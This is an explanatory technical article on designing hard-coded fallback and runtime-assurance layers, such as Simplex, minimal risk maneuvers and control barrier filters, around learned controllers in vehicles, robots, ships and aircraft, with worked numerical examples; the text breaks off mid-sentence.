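# Designing Hard-Coded Fallback Behaviors for Learned AI Policies

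## What a fallback layer is and where the practice comes from

A fallback layer is a set of fixed, hand-written rules that monitors a system run by a learned policy and takes over when a specified condition holds. The learned policy is the trained model that normally chooses the system's actions, such as how a car steers, where a robot arm moves next or what a chatbot writes. The fallback layer is usually much simpler, and when it takes over, it does something basic like braking, cutting power or refusing a request.

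A driverless shuttle traveling along a city road at 15 meters per second (54 km/h) might use a learned planner to choose its speed and steering many times a second. One rule backs up the planner by braking the shuttle to a stop if the sensors report an obstacle in its path closer than a set distance. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*. If hard braking slows the shuttle by 6 m/s every second, that distance is 225/12, or about 19 meters. The set distance must be longer than this to prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle, because the sensors and brakes take time to respond.

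This layer is small but has all the usual parts. The monitor reads the distance to the nearest obstacle, the trigger compares it with the set distance, and the fallback action is the hard stop. Once the lane is clear, control returns to the planner. This step is called hand-back, and engineers have to design it like any other. The trigger can fail in two ways. In a needless activation, the shuttle brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag that the planner would have driven over without harm, and a standing passenger falls. In a missed activation, the rule fires too late or not at all, and the shuttle hits someone.

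Whether a rule like this is worth having depends on three things. The first is how the rule and the policy affect each other. A planner that always trains with the brake as a backup may never learn to slow down by itself, and each intervention leaves the shuttle in a situation the planner did not choose. The second is how, and how often, the triggers misfire. The third is whether preventing a few deaths justifies bruising many passengers.

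### Why put a crude rule over a capable model

The braking rule cannot drive the shuttle on its own because it cannot turn a corner. The planner can, but nobody can state in advance what it will do in every situation. Its behavior depends on a very large number of numerical weights fitted to data, and engineers have no complete written specification of good driving to check those weights against. Road tests and simulations cover only some situations. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, faces severe difficulties of scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to large models. They prefer to put checkable boundaries around the model, including a verified controller that can step in while the machine is running,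 rather than make the model the machine's trusted core.

The braking rule fits on one line, and an engineer who knows the brakes and the road surface can check it for every speed and distance the shuttle could meet. This proves that the shuttle stops in time if the reported distance is right, but that distance may itself come from a learned detector. If the detector overestimates the distance, the shuttle may brake too late even though the rule is correct.

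A fallback layer also differs from a constraint that developers train into the model. They could penalize the planner during training for every near miss, or reward a language model for refusing dangerous requests. Such training can make the bad behavior rarer, but the learned tendency is spread through the same weights as everything else the model does. Engineers can't simply read it from those weights, and further training or an unfamiliar input may weaken it. The braking rule is outside the model, so engineers can inspect it separately, and it stays the same when they install a new planner.

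The trained constraint can use everything the model extracts from the scene, so a planner might learn to treat a plastic bag and a child differently. The rule can't make that distinction because it uses only distance. A developer can use both the constraint and the rule in the same system.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers faced the same problem well before learned planners were common, in ordinary software that had grown too complex to verify. In the mid-1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture to address it. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives an early account. Sha later summed up the idea in the title of a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under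 Sha, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. A programmer has two sorting programs: Bubble Sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct, and a faster one that is too complicated to prove correct. The programmer runs the faster one inside a wrapper that only lets it rearrange the items, so it cannot lose or add any. When it finishes, a check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If the check fails, or if a timer runs out first, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead.

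The output is now correct whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that even a human could replace the fast program without invalidating the proof. The timer also limits the wait, because the fast program can run only so long before Bubble Sort starts. In the terms used for the shuttle, the check and the timer are the trigger, and Bubble Sort is the fallback action.

The proof holds only if three easily overlooked conditions are met. The unverified program cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple one gets computing time when it needs it, and the simple one works correctly under every fault the designers have allowed for. On the shuttle, the braking rule must still work if the planner crashes or uses too much processor time.

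One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. The pump has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient's behavior. Another is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. Boeing developed the normal controller for the 777, and it optimizes flight over a wide range of conditions. The second uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The 777 should stay within the range of flight that the second controller can keep stable, even while the normal controller is flying it.

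A steering command for a flying or driving machine is harder to check than a list, because no quick test can show that the command is the right one. Simplex uses a weaker test, which checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) call the parts the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module beforehand, but not the advanced controller. Phan and colleagues add that such architectures become more important as advanced controllers start to use machine learning.

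The idea applies less neatly to driving. Whether a list is sorted depends only on the list, but whether it is safe to drive on depends on people and vehicles that the sensors may have missed. The shuttle's braking rule also abandons the trip and leaves the vehicle stopped in the road, whereas Bubble Sort finishes the sorting and the 747's control laws keep flying the plane, only less well.

### When a trip cannot go on

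In the automotive industry, fallback design starts from that kind of abandoned trip. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3 the system drives, but a human has to take over on request. At levels 4 (the shuttle's level) and 5, no human has to be ready, so the system itself must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition" when the trip cannot or should not continue. Braking in lane or pulling onto a shoulder to reach that condition is called a minimal risk maneuver.

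A vehicle may begin the maneuver because of a fault or because it is leaving its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to work in, as when fog closes in on a shuttle built for clear weather. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the vehicle's performance throughout the maneuver. It does not cover how the vehicle should detect a failure and decide to begin, on the grounds that there are many possible causes and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them.

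### Faults, and harm without a fault

Two other standards cover different ways a vehicle can become dangerous. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in electrical and electronic parts, such as a loose cable or a memory chip that corrupts a value. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, usually shortened to SOTIF, deals with risk that remains when nothing is broken. This risk comes from insufficiencies, meaning that the designers' specification left out a situation or the system as built does not perform well enough in it.

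Errors of learned perception mostly belong under SOTIF. A detector that misses a pedestrian may have carried out every calculation as designed, so a diagnostic program finds no fault. A second copy of the same network would miss the same pedestrian in the same image, so the duplication that protects against a dead sensor doesn't help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, also separates functional safety from "operational safety", a close relative of SOTIF, and lists "false/missed detection" under the second.

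A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows why the distinction matters. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked too late, ran over her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet.

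The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs this sequence from an investigation Cruise commissioned. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure as a source of the crash. A mapping error helped set the vehicle moving, but Koopman argues that any such system must handle mapping errors because they are inevitable. The pedestrian's legs were in the cameras' view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

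The pullover was itself a fallback action, and it made the harm worse because the vehicle acted on incorrect information about its surroundings. The vehicle stopped because of a much cruder rule, which responded to wheel slip and did not require detecting a person. The trapped pedestrian's body resisted the motion and one front wheel spun, which triggered a degraded mode that brought the vehicle to a halt. Otherwise the dragging might have continued for up to 100 feet.

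### How minimal the risk has to be

The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. J3016 defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, and Koopman says the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. In January 2020, the British standards body, BSI, defined it as a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised". By June, BSI had changed the definition to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk, and its *Minimal risk condition* (2023) keeps that definition.

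International regulators have also been changing the name. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The drafting papers from that spring use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". The question of where the vehicle stops remains unsettled. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the draft, notes that the text neither defines an unsafe location nor requires a manufacturer to report when its vehicle reaches the condition in one.

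The vagueness makes it hard to tell when an automated system has failed. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a vehicle that hits a deer, loses the sensors it needs to see whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and stops in its lane with its hazard lights on. Under J3016 this can count as a minimal risk condition, because it is the best this system can do in its damaged state. A vehicle with a broken driveshaft might stop in the same spot, but there no driver, human or automated, could have done better.

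The Center proposes separating the *attainable* minimal risk condition, which the vehicle can reach with its automation in its current state, from the *expected* one, which it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle. After the deer strike, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, and the automation has fallen short of it. If the definition of level 4 uses only the attainable condition, it becomes circular, because a system that can only stop in its lane would always reach its own minimal risk condition and would qualify as level 4 however poor its design. The shuttle's braking rule is such a system, so a dead stop in a lane of 54 km/h traffic could satisfy J3016 even with a clear shoulder two meters to the right.

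## Choosing what the system should fall back to

A dead stop is the simplest fallback for the shuttle, but often not the best. Engineers have to find any better action in advance, because a fixed rule can only choose among actions that somebody has prepared.

### Comparing the actions that remain

The work starts with a list of situations in which the policy may fail. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the standard on minimal risk maneuvers, gives a starting point. Besides faults and exits from the operational design domain, it names the level 3 driver who does not take over on request. For each situation the engineers write down what the vehicle can still do, because the fault that stops the planner may also rule out some of the fallbacks. They then compare the risks of the remaining actions in that particular place, counting people outside the vehicle as well as those inside.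 For the shuttle, the list might begin like this:

| What goes wrong | Actions still available | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fog closes in | Crawl to a parking bay, pull onto the shoulder, stop in the lane | Drivers behind, who see the shuttle late |
| The right-hand sensors die | Stop in the lane, pull over without a view to the right | Drivers behind, or a cyclist on the right |
| The steering motor fails | Brake in a straight line | Anyone ahead, if the road bends |
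| A police officer waves traffic off the road, and the planner cannot interpret the gesture | Stop, creep to the curb, call a remote operator | People waiting for an ambulance behind the shuttle |

The shuttle risks a collision both on the way to its stopping place and while it stands there. If *m* is the chance of a collision on the way, *r* the chance per minute while it is stopped, and *T* the number of minutes until somebody moves it, the total risk is roughly *m* + *rT*. Pulling over usually has a higher *m* and a lower *r* than stopping in the lane.

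Suppose, with invented figures, that pulling over with damaged sensors adds a 20 in 100,000 chance of a collision, and that each minute stopped in the lane instead of on the shoulder adds 1 in 100,000. Pulling over is then safer if the shuttle will be stopped for more than 20 minutes. So the right fallback depends partly on how soon a recovery crew can arrive. A real comparison would also weight each collision by its severity and include harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as the delayed ambulance.

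### Straight stop, in-lane stop and shoulder stop

The ISO 23793-1 standard classifies minimal risk maneuvers by whether they end in a traffic lane or on the road shoulder. It sets detailed requirements and tests only for the two simplest types, both of which end in the lane.

In a straight stop, the vehicle brakes without following the lane. It needs working brakes, some ability to detect what is ahead and enough stability to avoid swerving. This option suits straight roads and is for a vehicle that can no longer steer along the road or find its lane. If the shuttle brakes from 15 m/s at a moderate 4 m/s², it travels about 28 meters. On a bend with a 200-meter radius, it would end up about 2 meters to the side of the lane's path, enough to cross the marking.

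An in-lane stop adds steering, so the automation must still be able to locate the lane boundaries, using painted markings or, where there are none, other cues such as crash barriers or a digital map. A shoulder stop also crosses a lane boundary, so the automation must check that the shoulder is clear and that no one is approaching alongside. Stopping in a better place therefore requires more working equipment, and the failure that triggered the maneuver may have disabled some of it. The framework allows for this by covering changes from one type of stop to another.

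ISO describes the aim as stopping in the safest achievable way, which may not be the quickest. The vehicle may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. Once the maneuver begins, the automation cannot return to normal driving by itself, so ISO reserves the maneuver for cases in which it can't continue driving. If the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain, waiting briefly for conditions to change counts as ordinary driving.

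ISO would put the shuttle's braking rule in a separate category, collision avoidance, which reacts to objects during normal driving and keeps running during any minimal risk maneuver. A shuttle with only this rule has no fallback for fog or a failed steering motor. The standard also distinguishes a "failure mitigation strategy", a basic function of the vehicle itself that stops it when a failure has completely disabled the automation.

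### The numbers in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets specific timings for some of these principles. It covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system that drives at up to 130 km/h on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the minimal risk maneuver, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start immediately.

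During the maneuver, the system must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder after a severe failure, or very briefly, for example to rouse the driver. Braking above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency maneuver, which the regulation allows only when a collision is imminent. A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 meters in the ten seconds after the system requests a human, and another 163 meters while braking at the limit, more than half a kilometer in all. The regulation therefore depends on the automation to keep driving properly during those ten seconds. That is reasonable when the car is approaching roadworks, but much less so when the perception system has started to miss things without registering a fault.

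The car has to stop in the place that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". If it can't change lanes, it must stop in its own. It can change lanes only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear, no failure makes the move unsafe, and there is free space. Even if the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must assume that one is approaching at the edge of their range. In an ordinary traffic lane, it must assume that this vehicle is going 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to 160 km/h.

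Regulators allow tighter gaps in a fallback maneuver than in normal driving. An ordinary lane change can force an approaching driver to brake at up to 3 m/s², but a fallback lane change can force braking at up to 3.7 m/s². A fallback move toward the shoulder can also leave a gap of half a second, where an ordinary lane change must leave a full second. In effect, regulators accept some extra risk to passing traffic so that the vehicle can stop in a better place.

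The regulation also lets a system exceed 60 km/h in normal driving only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk maneuver. A car that can only stop in its own lane is limited to the lower speed, however well it drives the rest of the time. This answers part of the circularity problem with level 4, because a weak fallback now puts the manufacturer at a disadvantage.

These figures come from the March 2023 text, which regulators have since amended. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarizes a supplement that restricts ordinary lane changes and revises the wording on engine restarts. It mentions no change to the ten seconds or the 4 m/s². Regulators are due to vote on a further supplement in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

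### Ladders of fallbacks

Regulation 157 already contains a short ladder: the shoulder if the car can reach it, otherwise the lane. A longer one comes from three engineers at a Chinese robotics company. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a robot whose learned policy and other planning software propose 8 or 16 short movements at a time. A hand-written filter rejects any movement that would, for example, hit something, exceed a joint limit or leave the robot unable to brake in time. If no movement survives, the robot works through four steps:

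1. Safe stop: it carries out a braking maneuver that engineers have verified beforehand.
2. Recover: it backs up to the last point at which it had an acceptable movement.
3. Replan: it generates a larger and more varied set of movements over a shorter time span, and filters them again.
4. Escalate: it asks a human to take control remotely, and saves the data for later study.

The robot tries these steps in order until one succeeds. Success presumably means having an acceptable movement again, because the first step, a stop, is supposed to work every time, and the robot would otherwise never reach the later steps. Stopping removes the time pressure, and the slower steps then try to get the robot moving.

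The safety guarantee assumes that the robot can always brake safely. The engineers check the braking maneuver for every state in which the robot is meant to operate, and the filter allows a movement only if the robot could still brake safely at the end of it. If safe braking is possible before the first movement, it therefore remains possible after each one. This reasoning fails if a heavy load lengthens the stopping distance, the depth sensor misses a glass door, or a person steps into the robot's path after the check. Zhong and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee.

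They also measured what the caution costs, in simulated robot-arm tasks with 600 runs of each version:

| Version | Completed the task | Collided | Got stuck | Used the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| With the filter and ladder | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| With a learned model also ranking the movements | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The filter and ladder prevented most of the collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Using a second learned model to rank the movements that passed the filter brought the stuck rate back down. This model could not override the filter's rejections. Zhong and colleagues argue that engineers should always publish the fallback rate next to the collision rate, because a robot that never moves would look excellent on collision rate alone.

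### When stopping does harm

A stuck car can obstruct a whole street, while a stuck robot arm mostly wastes time. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects 11 incidents from news reports, a California Assembly hearing and documents from San Francisco officials, and classifies each by the part of the driving system that fell short: perception, planning, control or a combination.

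In early 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in the hospital. It blocked an ambulance until first responders steered it out of the way. The robotaxi hit nobody, so a safety record that counts only collisions would not include the incident.

In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood and could not clear the road. Comparing risks for a single vehicle would miss this problem, because a stop that is tolerable for one car may close a street when ten cars stop together. Vehicles that share software and a network can fail at the same time, as they did in a later power outage in the city.

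Pulling over doesn't always solve the problem either. During severe weather in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over and stopped, as designed, but they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and police officers had to move vehicles.

These cases show that a stop can do harm, but not how often. Tandon and colleagues don't describe how they found the incidents, and they call their list a small sample. One of the 11 incidents involves a food delivery robot, and at least two involve vehicles that should have stopped and didn't, including one that drove away from police officers. News reports also rarely show which rule stopped a vehicle, or why. Most importantly, fallback stops that prevent crashes rarely make the news, so the list has no successful stops to compare with the failures.

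There is still a good case for stopping. A car that has lost its view of the road gets more dangerous with every meter it drives, and halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Tandon and colleagues agree that a vehicle with a mechanical fault or sensors degraded by weather does best to stop as soon as possible and wait. They mainly criticize vehicles that could still move but cannot interpret a police officer's wave or the layout of an emergency scene.

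The right fallback therefore depends heavily on what has failed. If the automation can't detect free space or can't steer into it, an immediate stop is usually right, even in a bad place. If it can do both but can't interpret the scene, creeping to the curb may be better than stopping in the lane, which leaves the people nearby to deal with the stopped car. The case for moving is stronger on a narrow street, in fast traffic or near an emergency, and weaker when someone may be close to the wheels or under the car, as in the Cruise crash.

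Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to recognize gestures and follow spoken instructions. One gesture recognizer they cite was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, though only under controlled conditions. This would add useful fallback actions, but it would also make the fallback depend on learned perception, and a misread gesture could send the car into the scene it should avoid. A remote operator is another option, but it adds some delay and needs a network connection that may fail in the same emergency.

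### Aircraft and ships

An airplane can't stop in midair, so its fallback has to keep it flying until it reaches a runway. This is why the Boeing 777's backup is a complete set of control laws. A car's fallback may need brakes and sensors for only a few more seconds, but an aircraft's designers have to provide in advance enough control, sensing and power for the rest of the flight.

A ship must run its thrusters continuously to hold its position against wind and current. Holding position can also be the wrong choice, for example if the boat next to it is on fire. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) built a fallback to cover the time between an alarm and a human operator on shore taking control. Research they cite suggests this takeover can last more than 20 seconds on inland vessels and minutes on merchant ships. The 2024 draft of the International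 Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships requires a predefined fallback state that a human can override at any time.

In their fallback, software marks the water in a camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water with some margin. It numbers the paths and adds option 0, to hold position. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, then picks one of these options. If it picks a path, the boat follows it at one knot. The boat also holds position if the model takes too long or returns an invalid answer, or if no path stays on the water with the required margin.

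Christensen and colleagues tested the choice of fallback on 40 harbor scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used AI image editing to add the fires and signs. At least 11 people judged the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them marked it so. Up to three options could count as best.

| Way of choosing | Acceptable choice | Best choice |
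|---|---|---|
| Best model, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% |
| Always take the path farthest to the right | 50% | 13% |

Holding position, the natural default, was acceptable in fewer than half the scenes. The scenes were chosen because the right action in them depends on what an object means, so this result doesn't estimate how often holding position is acceptable in ordinary harbor traffic. But it shows that a single fixed action can be wrong quite often in the situations that call for a fallback.

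The model's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. With 40 scenes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 80% for the model and from 31% to 60% for holding position. The winning model was also the best of about 20 models and settings tried on these same scenes, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Even with that advantage, its choice was unacceptable in about a third of the scenes. It took about 16 seconds to answer, while a faster setting took about 7 and made an acceptable choice in 60% of scenes. Stronger models have since replaced those tested.

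The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. The best models scored 0.87 out of 1 for describing the hazard, what it implied and a sensible response in general terms. Many of the poor descriptions came from models missing diver's flags or people in the water, which are small and easy to confuse with buoys.

In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the model's choice left the boat on average 0.3 meters closer to the fire after 10 seconds, but 3.5 meters farther away after 60 seconds. Keeping course brought it 4.3 meters closer after 60 seconds. Holding position left the distance unchanged, so it did slightly better than the model for the first few seconds. The researchers also ran the system five times on a real boat with a diver's flag, and an operator took over by joystick each time. They triggered the alarm by hand, and the model they used needed about 30 seconds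 to choose.

The fixed menu limits the damage a bad choice can do, because every path on it stays on open water and away from the shore. But that check covers only what the software can distinguish from water. The software can't detect a diver below the surface, so the menu can include a path straight over the diver, and only the model's reading of the flag keeps the boat from taking it.

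## Where to place the rule: switching, correcting or selecting

Even the right fallback action fails if it starts too late. A car two feet from a wall and traveling toward it at 100 mph can no longer avoid crashing, because even with hard braking it needs roughly 100 meters or more to stop.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this car to distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule, so the car stays in that set until it touches the wall. The safe set contains only the states from which the car can still avoid breaking a rule, given the limits of its brakes and steering. The car left the safe set long before it came within two feet of the wall.

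The shuttle needs *v*²/12 meters to stop from speed *v* when braking at 6 m/s². Its safe set is every state in which any stationary obstacle is at least that far away: 19 meters at 15 m/s and 2 meters at 5 m/s. On ice, where braking might be limited to 2 m/s², the distance at 15 m/s rises to 56 meters.

From any state in the safe set, at least one available command keeps the shuttle in the set. A layer that blocks every command leading out of the set therefore always has a safe command left. It can switch to a backup controller, correct the command just enough to make it safe, or select a safe plan from several the planner proposes.

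The layer also needs a way to tell whether a state is in the set. One formula is enough for the shuttle, but engineers usually can't write one for a machine with dozens of variables. A computer can instead simulate the fallback from a given state. If the simulated machine breaks no rule and ends somewhere it can remain, such as at a standstill, the starting state is safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method adapts more easily when the surroundings change, but that errors grow as the simulation runs further ahead.

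### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture is the standard way to switch. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the decision module predicts the state the machine would be in one step after following the planner's command. If that state is in the safe set, the module passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command. Suppose the module checks the shuttle every 0.1 seconds, and the planner keeps driving at 14 m/s toward an obstacle it hasn't detected. The shuttle needs 16.3 meters to stop from that speed.

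| Distance now | Distance one step later | Enough to stop? | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 m | 18.6 m | Yes | Planner's |
| 18.6 m | 17.2 m | Yes | Planner's |
| 17.2 m | 15.8 m | No | Full braking |

The shuttle starts braking 17.2 meters from the obstacle and stops about 0.9 meters short of it. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, the shuttle would travel another 2.8 meters and hit the obstacle.

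The guarantee follows from the same step-by-step reasoning used for the robot that can always brake. If the shuttle starts in the safe set, neither an approved planner command nor the backup controller can take it out of the set. The proof assumes that the module has the shuttle's true state, that the model of the brakes is accurate and that the backup controller works as its designers verified.

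Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* that the hard part is leaving the complex controller in charge as much as possible, since a module could stay safe by always using the backup controller. Their module, built for a one-tenth-scale racing car, computes every state the car could reach over a short period, allowing for uncertainty in its measurements and model. It switches to the backup if the region these states cover touches an obstacle or the region another car could reach. However, it assumes the other car keeps a constant speed and direction, so the guarantee doesn't cover a sudden swerve.

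### Checking the backup at run time

Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for many machines nobody has one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each backup plan just before the machine might need it. Their system repeats the following steps:

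1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with this one and should end somewhere safe, such as at a standstill.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence.
4. If the sequence keeps the machine safe indefinitely, the module stores it in place of the old one and sends the first command.
5. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module sends the next command from the sequence already in storage.

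The machine therefore always has a checked plan to fall back on, even if both controllers are faulty. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe as long as the first stored sequence is safe and the module never accepts an unsafe one.

They also prove a second property, which they call transparency. The advanced controller stays in charge at every step if it proposes only recoverable commands (those after which a safe sequence still exists), the backup controller finds a safe continuation whenever there is one, and the module accepts every safe sequence. These conditions are demanding. A poor backup controller makes the system override good commands, though it doesn't make the system unsafe.

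Tests of the design used simulated F-16s that all fly toward the center of a circle. The backup controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft, and these networks often do badly with more than two. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
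| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe by themselves but sent the planes on much wider detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex kept them closer to their intended routes because it intervened only when the planes were about to lose a safe way to continue.

The drawback is computing time. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, which works out to less than four times faster for 15. Checking a one-minute maneuver for 15 aircraft would then take about 16 seconds, while the system makes a new decision every two seconds. When a check is late, the stored sequence continues, so the delay isn't dangerous, but frequent delays would mean the advanced controller is rarely used. Checks are faster for simpler machines. For seven simulated robots moving in two dimensions,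 a check that allowed for sensor error took about 1.5 milliseconds.

### Planning with the fallback in mind

A car can't see over the crest of a hill, so it needs a safe fallback in case there are vehicles it has not detected. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner that takes an action only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, whatever hidden or visible vehicles do within the traffic rules and assumed limits on speed and acceleration. If the planner finds no such action, the car carries out the fallback that the planner checked one step earlier.

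The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state, the computed region of possible vehicle positions is at least as large as the true one, and the sensors detect everything in their line of sight.

In their simulated test, a car approaches a crest at 14 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s, and its view shrinks from 50 meters to 15. It can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so with a 15-meter view it can go no faster than about 11 m/s and still stop for a stationary vehicle. Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions:

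- **No filter:** the car held its speed and could not stop for a vehicle hidden behind the crest.
- **A filter added to an unchanged planner:** the car drove normally for about two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, it accelerated sharply until the filter stopped it again.
- **A planner that accounts for the fallback:** the car slowed down early, and the filter never had to intervene.

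Both safer versions stopped in time, so the last one's advantages are mainly comfort and predictability. The scenario was a single lane with one hidden obstacle, but the problem is general, because a planner that doesn't account for the filter keeps driving into situations where the filter has to act.

### Correcting the command

Full braking is a crude response to a command that is only slightly too fast. A correcting filter changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

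Engineers first choose a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. They then require every command to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0,

where d*h*/d*t* is how fast *h* changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, α(*h*) is large, so *h* may fall quickly. At the edge, α(*h*) is zero, so *h* may not fall at all and the machine can't cross. A function *h* for which some command always meets this condition is a control barrier function.

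For many machines, the rate of change of *h* depends on the command *u* in a simple way, and the condition becomes *a*·*u* + *b* ≥ 0. The number *b* includes α(*h*), and both *a* and *b* depend on the current state. If the planner's command *u*₀ meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. If not, the nearest command that does is

*u* = *u*₀ − *a*(*a*·*u*₀ + *b*)/|*a*|².

This formula works for a single condition if the machine can carry out the result. With several conditions or tight limits on the controls, the computer instead solves a small optimization problem at each step.

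Hobbs and colleagues use a car approaching a wall as an example. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². If *x* is its distance from the wall and *v* its speed, it can stop in time as long as *v*² is no more than 2*x*, so *h* = 2*x* − *v*². At 2 meters from the wall and 1 m/s, *h* = 3. Under acceleration *u*, *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *u*), which is −2 − 2*u* here. With α(*h*) = *h*, the condition is

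−2 − 2*u* + 3 ≥ 0, so *u* ≤ 0.5.

If the planner asks for full acceleration, *u*₀ = 1, the filter sends 0.5. The formula gives the same answer, with *a* = −2 and *b* = 1: 1 − (−2)(−1)/4 = 0.5. Repeating the calculation at other distances shows how the filter tightens, and how the choice of α affects it:

| Distance at 1 m/s | Highest acceleration allowed, α(*h*) = *h* | Highest acceleration allowed, α(*h*) = 2*h* |
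|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.5 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 1.0 m | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | −1 (full braking) | −1 (full braking) |

A Simplex module would allow full acceleration almost until the last row and then apply full braking, while the filter moves from acceleration to braking gradually. A steeper α gives the planner more freedom but makes the final intervention more abrupt.

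The hard part is finding *h*. Engineers can't just use the distance to the wall, because a command changes the car's acceleration, which affects the distance only later, through the speed. By the time the distance reaches zero, no command can prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large set of states that the controls can keep the system within the key challenge of this method.

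The guarantee also depends on the model. Suppose the road may slope downhill enough to add up to 0.2 m/s² to the car's acceleration. In the worst case, the brakes can then slow the car at only 0.8 m/s², so the safe set shrinks. If the engineers allow for this, the highest acceleration permitted at 2 meters drops from 0.5 to 0.1 m/s². If they don't, the car may hit the wall even though every command met the condition.

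### The filter on a fighter jet

In September 2024, engineers tested a related filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used to test new control software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot deliberately pushed against limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the filter adjusted the pilot's commands.

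The filter does not solve the minimal-change problem, which would have taken too much computing for a model with this many variables. It simulates a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, to see how close the aircraft is to the edge of the safe set. Then it mixes the two commands:

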